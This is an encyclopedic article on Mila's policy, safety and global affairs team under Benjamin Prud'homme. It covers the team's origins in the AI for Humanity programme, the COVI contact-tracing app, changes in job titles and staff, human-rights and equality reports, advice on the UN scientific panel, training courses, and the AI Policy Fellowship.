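# Mila's Policy, Safety and Global Affairs team under Benjamin Prud'homme

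## Mila and its AI for Humanity programme before 2023

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research institute in Montreal that specialises in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the neural networks behind most modern AI. A smaller group of employees works alongside the researchers on the social side of the technology, including ethics courses, advice to governments and applied projects with a public purpose. The lawyer Benjamin Prud'homme has led that group since 2020, first as director of the AI for Humanity programme and later as a vice-president whose title has changed more than once.

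### The institute

In March 2017 the Canadian government appointed CIFAR, a national research organisation, to run a pan-Canadian AI strategy and set up three centres of excellence: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The Université de Montréal and McGill University incorporated Mila that July, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal taking part. According to Mila's first *Annual Report*, for 2018–19, the four institutions had nine professors and 140 students to bring together in early 2018, and by March 2019 Mila had 41 professors and 306 researchers in all, most of them in one building in the Mile-Ex district. By 2023 Mila's community, including employees, had passed 1,400 people.

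Government grants provided C$6.0 million of Mila's C$7.1 million revenue in 2018–19, and Quebec's next budget included C$32.5 million for Mila's growth. Industry sponsorship then rose from under C$0.2 million to C$2.3 million in a year, but grants still supplied about two-thirds of revenue in 2019–20.

Mila's professors hold their posts at the universities and supervise their students there; some also work for companies such as Google or Facebook. Bengio was scientific director. A professional staff under Valérie Pisano, president and chief executive since 2018, handled finance, communications, events, partnerships and applied research for companies. The staff stayed small for a long time, with 60 people, then 71 in 2020–21 and 105 a year later. This staff also ran AI for Humanity. Mila professors may therefore have published on algorithmic fairness or sat on international committees without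 any help from Prud'homme's team, even where Mila's reports list their work and the team's under one heading.

### AI for Humanity under Myriam Côté

The 2018–19 report has a short chapter near the end on "socially responsible AI". Much of it describes Mila's presence on the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and in Forum IA Québec, a body the provincial government created to promote the sector. It also covers Mila's support for the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles unveiled in December 2018 and built on ten values, including privacy, equity and democratic participation.

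The rest of the chapter describes two research projects. In one, Kris Sankaran's team worked with the American Red Cross on making accurate maps of disaster areas from satellite images, since the sharp images relief agencies need are very expensive. In the other, Bengio's team generated pictures of what climate change would do, hoping to change people's behaviour. Nothing in the chapter concerns training officials or drafting policy.

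Mila's accounts list C$56,758 in spending under the heading "AI for humanity" in 2018–19, out of total expenses of C$6.8 million. The figure rose to C$135,650 the next year, but its share of total spending stayed at 0.8%. It may well leave out salaries and the research grants behind individual projects, so it is weak evidence of how much work was done. After March 2020 Mila merged this line into broader categories, and the published accounts no longer show what the programme cost.

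Its director in this period was Myriam Côté, an engineer with a doctorate from what is now Télécom Paris. She had previously run projects and industrial research at the Université de Montréal, according to Computer Vision News (2021). Côté signed the Montreal Declaration on Mila's behalf. Her entry in *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists AI for Humanity as the last of Mila's four missions, after research, education and technology transfer.

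Mila's web page *AI for humanity*, from about 2019, suggests that the programme was then more a label for existing work than a department. Much of it consisted of other people's initiatives that Mila supported. A professor at Université Laval led the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI, which received C$1.5 million a year from Quebec's research fund and its partners. An outside organisation, AI Impact Alliance, ran the conference listed on the page. Angelique Mannella and the McGill professor Doina Precup created the AI for Good Summer Lab, a seven-week course for 30 women from across Canada. BiaslyAI, a tool for finding gender bias in written text, was more closely tied to Mila.

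Mila also described a larger role for itself in the Declaration over time. In 2019 it wrote that some of its researchers had contributed to the text. On a later page, still online in April 2024, it said it had "pioneered the responsible AI movement" by creating the Declaration in partnership with the Université de Montréal. The 2019 account is probably more accurate.

In the same 2021 interview with Computer Vision News, Côté said she left because Mila had changed a great deal and she felt it was time to let new management take the lead. Montreal was by then an established AI hub, and she thought she could be more useful in Europe. She joined a Belgian company that worked on language learning, but her visa came through just as the pandemic arrived, and she ended up consulting instead. She didn't say when she left Mila, but the timing of her visa suggests it was no later than early 2020.

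### Prud'homme's arrival

Prud'homme came from law and politics. *Mtre Benjamin Prud'homme* (Boivin-Breton, 2019), a profile for the Montreal Bar, covers his career up to December 2019. He joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and practised family law at the Montreal firm Robinson Sheppard Shapiro, often before the Superior Court and the Court of Appeal. In October 2018 he left to advise the federal justice minister, Jody Wilson-Raybould, and then her successor, David Lametti. From March 2019 he advised the foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, on human rights and multilateral relations. The profile doesn't mention AI or Mila.

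Prud'homme's entry on Mila's staff pages is dated 10 March 2020, so he probably arrived that winter. The surviving copy of the entry shows a later title, which leaves his first job uncertain. His earliest title on record is "Director, AI for Humanity", in the management list of Mila's *Annual Report* (2020), published that December. He may have taken over directly from Côté in the spring. The dates fit, but only the December title is certain. The previous year's management list included no one from AI for Humanity, so the programme seems to have first gained a place in the institute's senior management under Prud'homme.

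### The COVI contact-tracing app

Prud'homme's first large public project at Mila was COVI, a phone app for tracing the spread of COVID-19 in Canada, which had little to do with the programme's earlier work. A group under Bengio proposed the app in May 2020, and *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) set out its design. Prud'homme was one of 25 authors, and only he and Pisano gave Mila as their sole affiliation. Six other people were corresponding authors for the paper and its specialist parts, such as privacy and public health, so his share of the work is hard to isolate.

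Most tracing apps worked on a yes-or-no basis. They used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and warned those phones when a user tested positive. COVI was to send earlier, graded warnings. Each user would enter their age, health conditions and any symptoms. A machine-learning model on the phone would combine these with the record of encounters to estimate how likely the user was to be infected and how contagious they had been on each recent day. If the estimate for a past day changed substantially, the phone would notify the phones that had been nearby that day, and they would recompute their own estimates.

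Bengio and colleagues illustrated this with two users, Alice and Bob, who spend time together. Three days later, Bob's phone uses new information to calculate that he was probably contagious when they met. Alice's phone then raises its estimate of her risk and displays a recommendation to reduce her contacts. This can happen before she has any symptoms and without anyone having taken a test. Both users see only recommendations approved by public health authorities, not numbers.

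COVI would have warned users earlier than a yes-or-no system, but with a greater risk to privacy. A yes-or-no system reveals nothing about people without a diagnosis, while COVI would have passed on information derived from the symptoms and medical history of people who had never been tested. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this extra risk and judged it acceptable given the emergency. Training the model also required real data, so users could volunteer theirs, under a pseudonym, to a central server.

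The design kept personal data on the phone by default and did not use GPS. An independent non-profit, not Mila or the government, would hold the volunteered data and delete it after the pandemic, and health authorities would receive only aggregates. The white paper's section on human rights includes commitments to offer the app in Indigenous languages, give marginalised communities a part in its governance, and bar any use for surveillance or punishment. The section's subject is close to Prud'homme's earlier field, though nothing shows that he wrote it.

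The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a separate non-profit not involved in the project, praised the breadth of the risk analysis but found much missing from it. The institute objected that Mila had not named the civil society organisations it said it had consulted, or made clear who would be accountable for harm if the app failed. It also objected to the design, because a user in a sparsely populated area who received a warning the day after an encounter could often work out whom it came from.

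The most serious objection was that nobody had shown the app would work. Mila had trained the model on synthetic data, had not yet released the code, and did not appear to have tested whether people would act on the recommendations. Without that evidence, users could not judge whether the benefit justified sharing their data. Part of this was unavoidable, since real data could only come from people using the app, but that also made the app hard for a government to endorse.

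The federal government declined to adopt COVI, Mila's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* (Patriquin, 2020) reported on 4 June that the government was uncomfortable with the amount of data COVI would have collected. If so, it rejected COVI because of the feature that set it apart from simpler apps. Bengio wrote in *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic* that the team fully respected the decision. He acknowledged that the project had raised questions about effectiveness and governance.

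A note added to the white paper in July said that COVI would not be released to the public, to avoid splitting users between competing apps, and that its code was planned for publication for researchers and other governments. The federal app, COVID Alert, came out on 31 July and gave the simpler kind of warning, after a reported positive test. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App* reports that nine provinces and territories adopted it.

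### From research projects to policy and training

The rest of AI for Humanity's work in 2020 still consisted of research projects. Mila highlighted three in its report for 2019–20: the climate pictures, the gender-bias tool, and a McGill group's attempt to detect trolls who interfere in political events on social media. In its *Impact Report 2020-21*, Mila replaced the troll project with two projects on exploitation. Infrared, led by the McGill professor Reihaneh Rabbany, searched online advertisements for patterns typical of human trafficking rings. AIMS, a collaboration with the non-profit The Future Society, was to read the statements that some countries require companies to publish about slavery in their supply chains, and check them against the law.

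That report also includes the first item specifically about policy, a joint call with UNESCO for proposals on blind spots in AI policy. The call led to a book in 2023.

The larger change came in 2022, when Mila created a "Public Policy and Learning" stream inside AI for Humanity and recruited Anna Jahn to direct it. Jahn arrived that spring from the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian policy organisation. Over five years there, she had run a leadership fellowship and built an academy for policymakers, according to the biographical note *Anna Jahn*. According to Mila's *Impact Report 2021-22*, the new stream was meant to train students, partner companies and startups in responsible AI, and to enable Mila to take part in debates on regulation at home and abroad.

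In autumn 2022 the team started TRAIL, a five-week course in responsible research practice for Mila's own students, and filled every place. Rose Landry, Mila's AI ethics lead, spoke for the course. Her staff entry dates from June 2019, so she joined Mila before Prud'homme. In October Mila and UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, presented a white paper on how local governments should use AI.

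The same report covers Mila's part in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, but the people it names in GPAI roles were professors. Catherine Régis co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI, and Bengio co-led its committee on drug discovery.

By 2023 teaching was a large part of the programme. Mila reported a version of TRAIL for industry, a course for decision-makers called AI Policy Compass, and a first summer school on AI and human rights, with about 40 participants from 20 countries. In January it took over the AI4Good Lab, a summer lab it had only supported in 2019, and that year's edition had 80 participants instead of 30. The subjects were still those of responsible AI: bias, exploitation, rights and the use of AI in public services. AI for Humanity had no project of its own on the loss of human control over advanced systems, the danger Bengio began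 to warn about publicly in 2023.

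## The team's name, mandate, staff and place within Mila

Prud'homme has had at least four job titles at Mila since 2020. The fourth, in 2024, was the first to include the word "Safety", although the duties Mila lists for him do not mention safety. Mila seems not to have announced any of these changes, so most of the dates below show when a title was already in use. He may have taken the title some months earlier.

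### From AI for Humanity to "Policy, Safety and Global Affairs"

By 2023 Prud'homme had gone from director to executive director of AI for Humanity. Mila used that title when it announced *Missing Links in AI Governance*, the book it published with UNESCO that year. In April 2024 Mila's staff list gave his title as Vice-President, Policy, Society and Global Affairs. By October his official biography, Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme*, had "Safety" in place of "Society". Mila doesn't appear to have given a public reason for the change.

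The new title was still in use the following year. It appears in SCAI's *Benjamin PRUD'HOMME* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, where scientists met in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Mila's *Leadership Team*, the list of its executive committee, also used the title as of July 2025.

Mila held its first AI Policy Conference in January 2026 and listed Prud'homme in the programme under two titles, neither of which included "Safety". He was Vice President, Public Policy and Global Affairs, for his opening remarks, and Vice President, Policy and Global Affairs, for the panel he moderated and his closing remarks. Later that year CORIM, Montreal's council on international relations, interviewed him ahead of the Quebec election and introduced him as "Vice-Président, Politiques publiques et Affaires mondiales", the French version of the first title.

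Other biographies kept "Safety" throughout 2026. The word appeared in the OECD AI policy site's *Benjamin Prud'Homme* in May and in *Benjamin Prud’homme*, from the British research programme Responsible AI UK, in June. These are weak evidence because organisations that host biographies tend to reuse old text. The OECD's version still describes the 2023 UNESCO book as recent. Mila's own website is better evidence. Its current English profile, *Benjamin Prud'homme*, and the French counterpart both included the word in November 2026. But that text may also be old, because it refers to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment chaired by Bengio, by the name it had before its first full edition came out in January 2025.

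Mila may have shortened the title around the end of 2025 without changing the profile, or the shorter forms may just be informal. The two versions in one conference programme suggest loose usage, but CORIM's wording some months later makes a real change somewhat more likely. Without an announcement, neither explanation can be confirmed, and it would be a mistake to read the shorter forms as a retreat from safety. Prud'homme still held the post in November 2026, and it was still listed on Mila's profile as Policy, Safety and Global Affairs.

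### Four areas of responsibility

According to the October 2024 biography, Prud'homme leads Mila's work on AI governance and policy, learning and literacy, and responsible AI, as well as a portfolio of applied projects called "AI for Good". The Singapore and OECD biographies list the same four areas in slightly different words.

AI governance and policy means advising governments and international bodies on how to regulate and use AI. Prud'homme's stated interests in this field are multilateral forums, human rights and the inclusion of marginalised communities. The work also includes diplomacy. Mila received about two international delegations a month in 2025, according to its 2024–25 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*.

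Learning and literacy covers courses, mostly for people outside AI research such as public servants and company staff. In a job advertisement online in June 2026, Mila listed the main programmes of its Responsible AI Education team as AI Policy Compass, TRAIL, the AI Advantage course and custom training. The team wanted someone with at least a master's degree in a technical field who could turn research papers into practical exercises and teach in English and French.

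Responsible AI is harder to separate from other work because it is also part of the courses and applied projects. It includes consulting by Mila's Responsible AI Advisory, which in 2025 examined clients' products for unintended harms and recommended technical and procedural fixes. The advisory worked with the City of Vaudreuil-Dorion on chatbots that answer residents' questions, and with the company BrainBox AI on virtual engineering assistants for buildings.

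In its AI for Good projects, Mila develops software with outside partners for a social purpose. An older Mila job advertisement, *Chargé.e de projets appliqués, IA pour l'humanité /Applied AI project manager*, lists the trafficking, gender-bias and modern-slavery projects that Mila was already running in 2021, plus DISA, which measures regenerative farming practices. By November 2026, the website menu that accompanies Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* listed 11 applied projects.

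AI safety is not among the four areas, though it could come under AI governance and policy. Prud'homme's current profile lists his involvement in the International AI Safety Report among his outside roles, next to his appointments as an expert for the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO. The profile no longer describes his responsibilities at Mila, so Mila's latest description of them is from 2024. Apart from the title, that description would fit the AI for Humanity programme of 2023 almost as well. Technical safety posts can also be elsewhere in the institute. In 2026, Mila advertised a job in its Applied Machine Learning Research Team for a scientist to do applied research on AI safety.

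### Staff and reporting lines

Mila publishes no headcount, budget or organisation chart for the team. Mila's accounts for 2024–25 show C$54.7 million in expenses, with a single category for "projects, industry relationships and training", so any estimate of the team's cost would be a guess. The available information about the staff comes from job titles, biographies and job advertisements.

An undated advertisement for an applied project manager, probably from 2022 or 2023, gives the clearest reporting line. The manager would report to the executive director of AI for Humanity, Prud'homme's title in 2023. The manager would plan and budget projects, oversee hiring and deal with partners such as non-profits and members of marginalised communities.

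In 2023 Jérôme Solis joined what was by then the AI for Humanity department as director of applied projects. He led a team of project managers, according to *Jerome Solis*, a biography from the Toronto innovation centre MaRS. The managers probably stopped reporting directly to Prud'homme then. Solis, an engineer, had worked on machine-learning products at Element AI and Ada. His background was quite different from that of Prud'homme or of Anna Jahn, who studied social anthropology and African studies before going into public policy.

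Jahn ran the policy side, at first as Director of Public Policy and Learning. By August 2025 she was Senior Director of Public Policy and Inclusion, and she spoke for the institute when it presented the first members of its AI Policy Fellowship, a six-month programme for outside experts (Mila, 2025). She represented Mila at the ALL IN conference in Montreal that September. In January 2026 she attended Mila's own conference as executive director of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Her Mila profile, *Anna Jahn*, was still online in December, so the date she left is uncertain.

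Three other people had visible roles at the January 2026 conference:

- Isadora Hellegren, who led the fellowship, gave the opening remarks with Prud'homme.
- Sally Guy, head of government relations, hosted the day and moderated a panel on trust and democracy.
- Henri Vilandré, a policy adviser, moderated the discussion online.

They very likely worked under Prud'homme, since their jobs match his mandate and they ran an event that he opened and closed. This is an inference because the programme gives only their titles. Nobody listed in the programme had Jahn's old title.

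It is less clear whether training still belongs to the team. "Learning" was in Jahn's title in 2022 but not in 2025, and by January 2026 Shingai Manjengwa was Mila's senior director for education and development. Mila's *Gestionnaire de programme*, an advertisement from about the same time, places the people who run individual courses under a manager for responsible AI training but doesn't name anyone above that manager. On Mila's website in November 2026, continuing education had its own heading, while applied projects and "AI governance, public policy and inclusion" were both under AI for Humanity. Together these details suggest that training had become more separate from policy than it was in 2022, though a website menu is a poor guide to who reports to whom.

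### The studios for humanity and climate

In 2025 Mila launched three "studios", one each for AI for Humanity, AI for Climate and AI Safety. Each studio has its own engineering and design expertise and is meant to take projects from research to a working product. Mila also wants the studios to build open-source tools that later projects can reuse.

The AI for Humanity studio continues the kind of work Solis's group did. Its main early project is Allia, an AI assistant that helps families of autistic children apply for financial aid. Mila began the project with industrial partners in February 2025 because many families were missing out on aid after filing incomplete applications or getting too little guidance. By late 2025, families and community support workers across Quebec were trying it, but Mila had not yet reported whether it led to more successful applications.

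Mila says the climate studio aims to close the gap between technology and impact, so that AI can help address the climate crisis quickly and at scale. Josée Poirier led the studio in January 2026 and moderated a conference panel on AI in climate and humanitarian work. The studio gave Mila a dedicated group for climate work, which had been part of AI for Humanity since the climate pictures of 2019.

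According to his biographies, Prud'homme is responsible for the AI for Good portfolio. The Singapore biography dates from April 2025, after work on Allia had begun, so he probably oversees at least the humanity studio. However, Mila's impact report covers the studios and the Responsible AI Advisory in its chapter on AI adoption and innovation, alongside startups and industry contracts, and covers policy in a different chapter. Mila has a separate vice-president for AI solutions and technology, and some of the studios' engineers may well work for him.

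"AI for Humanity" has at different times been the name of a programme, a department, a studio and a section of the website. Only the department, as it was until about 2024, closely matches the team Prud'homme leads.

### The executive committee and neighbouring units

In July 2025 Mila's executive committee had nine members: chief executive Pisano, Bengio, interim scientific director Laurent Charlin, and six vice-presidents. The vice-presidents included Prud'homme and the heads of academic affairs, talent, and strategy. Policy had much more standing inside the institute than in Côté's time.

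At least three other units also dealt with governments or spoke about AI policy.

Communications and public affairs has had its own senior director, Ludovic Soucisse, since 2021. He previously worked at a law firm and as a political adviser in Quebec City. Mila's *Ludovic Soucisse* credits him with communication strategies that helped make AI regulation "one of the most important topics of our time". This gives a communications department a lot of credit, but it does show that part of Mila's public campaigning on regulation came from outside Prud'homme's team.

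The legal office overlapped with the team more directly. Justine Gauthier was both general counsel and head of AI governance, and Mila added her to its staff pages on the same day as Prud'homme. According to the World Economic Forum's *Justine Gauthier*, she led AI governance strategy at the organisational level. This presumably meant Mila's own rules and practices, but she also dealt with people shaping AI governance in Canada and abroad, work very close to Prud'homme's first area of responsibility. The office probably came under the executive vice-president, whose listing on Mila's site in April 2024 included corporate and legal affairs. By 2026 Gauthier had become vice-president for legal affairs at LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025.

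This overlap makes it hard to tell which group produced some of Mila's work. In 2025, for example, Mila's "AI Governance Team" and the research consortium IVADO wrote a guide to AI for Quebec's colleges and universities. The team's name could refer to Gauthier's group or to part of Prud'homme's.

Bengio has his own policy staff. In September 2025 his director of policy was Jonathan Barry, a former adviser to two Canadian prime ministers and two defence ministers, according to Carleton University's *Jonathan Barry*. In an advertisement online in January 2026, *Conseiller, Politiques IA et Sciences pour le Pr. Y Bengio*, Mila sought an adviser to support Bengio's work at Mila and LawZero and report to the director of policy.

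The adviser would brief Bengio on technical developments, draft legislative proposals and public submissions, and build relationships with elected officials. They would spend about 30% of their time travelling internationally. The post called for a graduate degree in an AI-related field, preferably a doctorate, and first-hand knowledge of research on the safety of advanced systems. Mila raised nearly C$2 million in donations in 2024–25 for Bengio's work on AI safety, public policy and risk.

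Bengio can therefore prepare a speech, a submission or a meeting with a minister without Prud'homme's team. The two groups may still help each other, but Bengio's policy positions on advanced AI are not, by default, the team's work.

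## Policy advice, training and human rights work

Prud'homme's team advises governments, runs courses and organises events where researchers meet officials. His own role is clearest in human rights, where in 2024 he co-organised Mila's first international conference on the subject and co-led a report on equality in AI. In much of the other work, the team organises, while Mila's professors, partner organisations or visiting fellows provide the expertise.

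### Human rights and equality

The conference Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI brought over 200 people to Mila for three days in February 2024. Prud'homme organised it with Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal. They wanted the institutions that govern AI to take account of human rights, and they invited people from government, universities, civil society and industry. Pisano moderated the opening conversation between Bengio, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study. Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024* covers the speakers and attendance but doesn't mention a joint statement or recommendations.

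*Missing Links in AI Governance*, a 2023 book from Mila and UNESCO, starts from the premise that AI policy had neglected some important problems. It collects work by different contributors, so its recommendations are theirs rather than a programme the team adopted.

Prud'homme and Paola Ricaurte, a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, led the work on *Towards Substantive Equality in AI*, published in November 2024. Mila produced it with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI, as a project of GPAI's responsible AI working group. Over 200 people from more than 50 countries took part in consultations or advisory processes, according to Mila and CEIMIA's *New policy report presents key recommendations for gender equality and diversity* (2024).

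Substantive equality means equality in people's actual circumstances, not just identical treatment. A hiring system may apply the same test to every applicant and still disadvantage women if it learned the test from a company's past decisions. The recommendations therefore go well beyond correcting biased software. They come under four headings:

- **Inclusive design:** fund projects that follow inclusive design principles, and use affirmative action to bring excluded groups into institutions.
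- **Participation:** give marginalised groups an active part in AI governance.
- **Transparency and accountability:** assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it, and give people clear enough information to challenge its results.
- **Access to justice:** make discrimination claims easier to bring, partly by easing the burden of proof on claimants.

The last two recommendations depend on each other. A person rejected by an automated system usually can't see how it treated others, so a right to sue is of little use if the claimant must prove discrimination without that information. They are probably also the hardest to get adopted, because they would increase legal risk for companies and public bodies.

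Mila and CEIMIA published a companion guide with steps for policymakers. Two partner organisations, Research ICT Africa and Derechos Digitales, then led roundtables in Dar es Salaam and Rio de Janeiro on applying the recommendations in their regions. In its account of this follow-up, Mila doesn't name a government that has adopted any of the recommendations.

### The UN scientific panel

In September 2024 Mila, Gill's office, the OECD and GPAI held an event at UN headquarters on the capabilities, opportunities and risks of AI. Afterwards 21 researchers and policy specialists, including Prud'homme according to Mila, signed the Manhattan Declaration, a set of ten principles sponsored by Bengio and Nelson. They committed to research on present harms and future risks, and to providing scientific expertise to the UN and other bodies working on AI governance. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks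 of the Center for AI Safety and senior people at Google and IBM. Such a mixed group could only agree on a general text, and the declaration doesn't call for any particular law.

After the UN announced plans for an independent scientific panel on AI, Mila held a workshop in January 2025 on how to design it. A policy paper followed in March. According to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*, the paper's recommendations covered governance structures that would ensure scientific rigour, ways to make the science more relevant to policymakers, and industry's role. Mila wanted to moderate industry participation rather than exclude companies, probably because companies know a great deal about advanced systems but also have a stake in how a panel describes them.

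The UN's panel broadly matches this advice. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the UN, they include 19 women and 21 men and come from all five UN regions. They serve in a personal capacity and don't represent a government, company or institution. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

It is harder to say whether the panel met Mila's aims on industry and policy relevance. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the private sector and government among the members' backgrounds. This is compatible with moderating industry's role, but serving in a personal capacity doesn't by itself remove a member's financial or professional ties.

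The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so it had a direct route to policymakers. The report contains no policy recommendations, and its value to governments is mainly as a shared body of evidence. Bengio told reporters that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" it, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The panel also left out military uses of AI.

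None of this shows that the UN followed Mila's paper, since others were giving similar advice. An Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), also sought to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy and influence on policy. Its acknowledgements thank Anna Jahn, Mila's head of public policy, for feedback. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, similarly argued in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel would succeed only if it could reconcile independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

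The panel's independence also drew early criticism. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not settled what independence meant or how to secure and demonstrate it. They work at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden, which had collaborated with Mila on the research roadmap discussed in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The co-chairs' reason for avoiding recommendations answers only part of the objection. Avoiding them may protect the panel from political pressure over policy, but conflicts of interest can also affect which evidence members select and how they weigh it.

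### Courses and briefings

Mila runs AI Policy Compass, a course for decision-makers, with the Public Policy Forum. Between its launch in 2023 and late 2024, the course ran six times, in Montreal, Ottawa and Toronto, for a total of 85 participants. In 2026, Mila advertised a session in French for early September.

AI Insights for Policymakers, which Mila and CIFAR started in 2024, connects officials with AI scientists to discuss particular policy issues. Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* explains that the programme is needed because many policymakers have little technical expertise and no clear way to reach scientists, while much of the information around them comes from people with vested interests. The programme has helped over 20 public and civil society organisations, but the total is uncertain because Mila gives this figure both for the whole period since 2024 and, apparently,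 for 2025 alone.

The summer school on responsible AI and human rights, a joint project with the Université de Montréal, again had about 40 participants in its second year. Mila still listed the school among its courses in November 2026. By then it also listed a course on using AI to raise productivity in the public service, whereas its training in earlier years was about rights and ethics.

Mila reached its largest audience through the Canada School of Public Service, the federal government's training body. Mila professors and other experts lectured there on the responsible use of AI in government, and the series reached over 5,000 public servants in 2023–24. That year, just over 250 people enrolled in Mila's own responsible AI courses, including the summer school.

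These figures count attendance and don't show whether an official later wrote a better rule or questioned a bad purchase because of what they had learned. Attending a lecture with thousands of people is also very different from spending a week working in a group of 40. Mila's total of 9,677 learners for 2024–25 combines courses with conferences, so it can't show how much the training itself grew.

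### The AI Policy Fellowship

The AI Policy Fellowship combined the team's three kinds of work. Over six months, 13 outside experts would each develop a policy project, work with Mila researchers and speak at events. The first group, which began in August 2025, included an evaluation specialist with the World Food Programme in a Kenyan refugee camp, a former leader of AI policy work at Meta, and a political scientist who had once been a platform worker.

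The fellows' projects fell under seven themes: AI safety and governance, adoption and productivity, media and democracy, substantive equality, climate, Indigenous rights, and public sector innovation. Each fellow had one or more advisers from a list of 17 people, most of them professors at Mila. Three of the advisers came from LawZero or Safe AI for Humanity, an earlier safety research project of Bengio's. Some fellows had an adviser from outside their field. Alesia Zhuk, a legal scholar studying AI in international courts, had Régis and the machine-learning researcher Laurent Charlin as advisers.

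The main public event was Mila's AI Policy Conference on 15 January 2026, with short talks by all 13 fellows on the programme. Prud'homme moderated a panel on connecting research with policy. Its speakers included Karim Bardeesy, parliamentary secretary to the federal industry minister. Other speakers wanted governments to take a broader view of expertise. The fellow Adio-Adet Dinika said that people who label data for AI companies in poorer countries are often the first to see the harm AI does, yet policymakers ignore them. According to Mila, Lynnsey Chartrand, who leads its Indigenous initiatives, argued that including Indigenous cultural data means asking permission and accepting a refusal.

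Events the day before covered AI in courts, AI's environmental harms, and chatbots' effects on mental health. The fellowship organised the mental health event with Mila's AI Safety Studio. BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact* was mainly about that event.

One of the fellows there, Helen Hayes of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, wrote *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, a policy paper on protecting young people who use chatbots. The paper compares Canadian law with rules abroad and draws on Gen(Z)AI, a youth assembly that Mila helped to run. The young people identified three main risks: emotional dependence on chatbots, relying on chatbots to think for them, and harmful content. The paper also cites a national survey in which 69% of respondents supported stricter federal regulation of AI.

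Hayes found two main gaps in Canadian law. The proposed Online Harms Act covered services that host content from users, so it left out chatbots, which generate the content themselves. Its approach of taking down harmful posts would also have done little about a private conversation that turns harmful in real time. The second gap is in the federal privacy law, which is over two decades old. In Hayes's reading, it doesn't protect what a company infers about a user, such as a psychological profile built from their conversations. That reading is open to dispute, since the definition Hayes quotes, "information about an identifiable individual", doesn't expressly exclude inferences.

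The paper's proposal has three parts. A revived Online Harms Act would require developers to assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot and periodically afterwards. The Act would also ban designs that encourage minors to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and require limits on how persistently it prolongs conversations. Privacy law would treat children's data, including inferences drawn from it, as sensitive by default. An independent regulator would audit chatbots, handle complaints and order changes.

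Hayes makes a good case that the existing rules don't fit chatbots, but the evidence that the proposed remedies would work is weaker. It consists of documented harms, public opinion and foreign laws, with no test of whether the proposed design limits reduce dependence. The youth evidence may also be narrower than it looks, because the assembly was planned for 100 participants in four cities but only the Toronto session was about chatbots. The remedies are also in some tension, since companies would have to keep less conversation data while giving regulators access to anonymised logs.

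Another finished paper, Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, argued that regulators need technical knowledge held mostly by the companies they regulate, a problem that Mila's own training is meant to address. If regulators rely on those companies for it, they risk capture, meaning that private interests come to shape public decisions. Von Knebel examined five ways to bring in outside knowledge, including staff exchanges, advisory councils and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. All had weaknesses. For example, only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics guidelines were ethicists.

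The six recommendations begin with better pay and research budgets for regulators. Von Knebel also suggested using several sources of expertise, disclosing meetings with companies, and making staff wait at least two years before joining a company they had overseen. Von Knebel acknowledges that waiting periods can put off good recruits, so that measure would work against the aim of attracting skilled staff.

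Parts of the argument also apply to Mila. Courses and briefings can give officials advice from outside the companies, but von Knebel warned that outside help can increase a regulator's dependence if it doesn't build its own expertise. Academic partners may also have ties to industry. Mila had 176 partner organisations in 2025, so its advice could have the same problem.

Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* lists five papers, four of them by members of the group of 13. The fifth is by Padmapriya Mohan, who worked with Jahn, Sally Guy and Henri Vilandré. Many of the other projects may have led only to talks or unpublished work. Hayes's and von Knebel's papers both carry a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily Mila's, so neither can be read as the team's position.

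There doesn't seem to have been a second cohort. Mila called the first one "inaugural", which suggests it expected more, but it now describes the whole programme as concluded.

### Advice on Canadian law and policy

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, along with a new privacy law. That bill and the proposed Online Harms Act both died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. Hayes wanted to revive the privacy and online harms proposals but did not call for reviving AIDA.

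The team's own position on AIDA is hard to establish. In November 2024, while the bill was still before Parliament, Prud'homme called for "robust regulatory frameworks" at the launch of the equality report, which federal minister Anita Anand attended. Prud'homme's published statement was about equality and didn't mention AIDA. Mila's current list of policy publications has no paper on the bill, but the team could still have made a parliamentary submission or given private advice.

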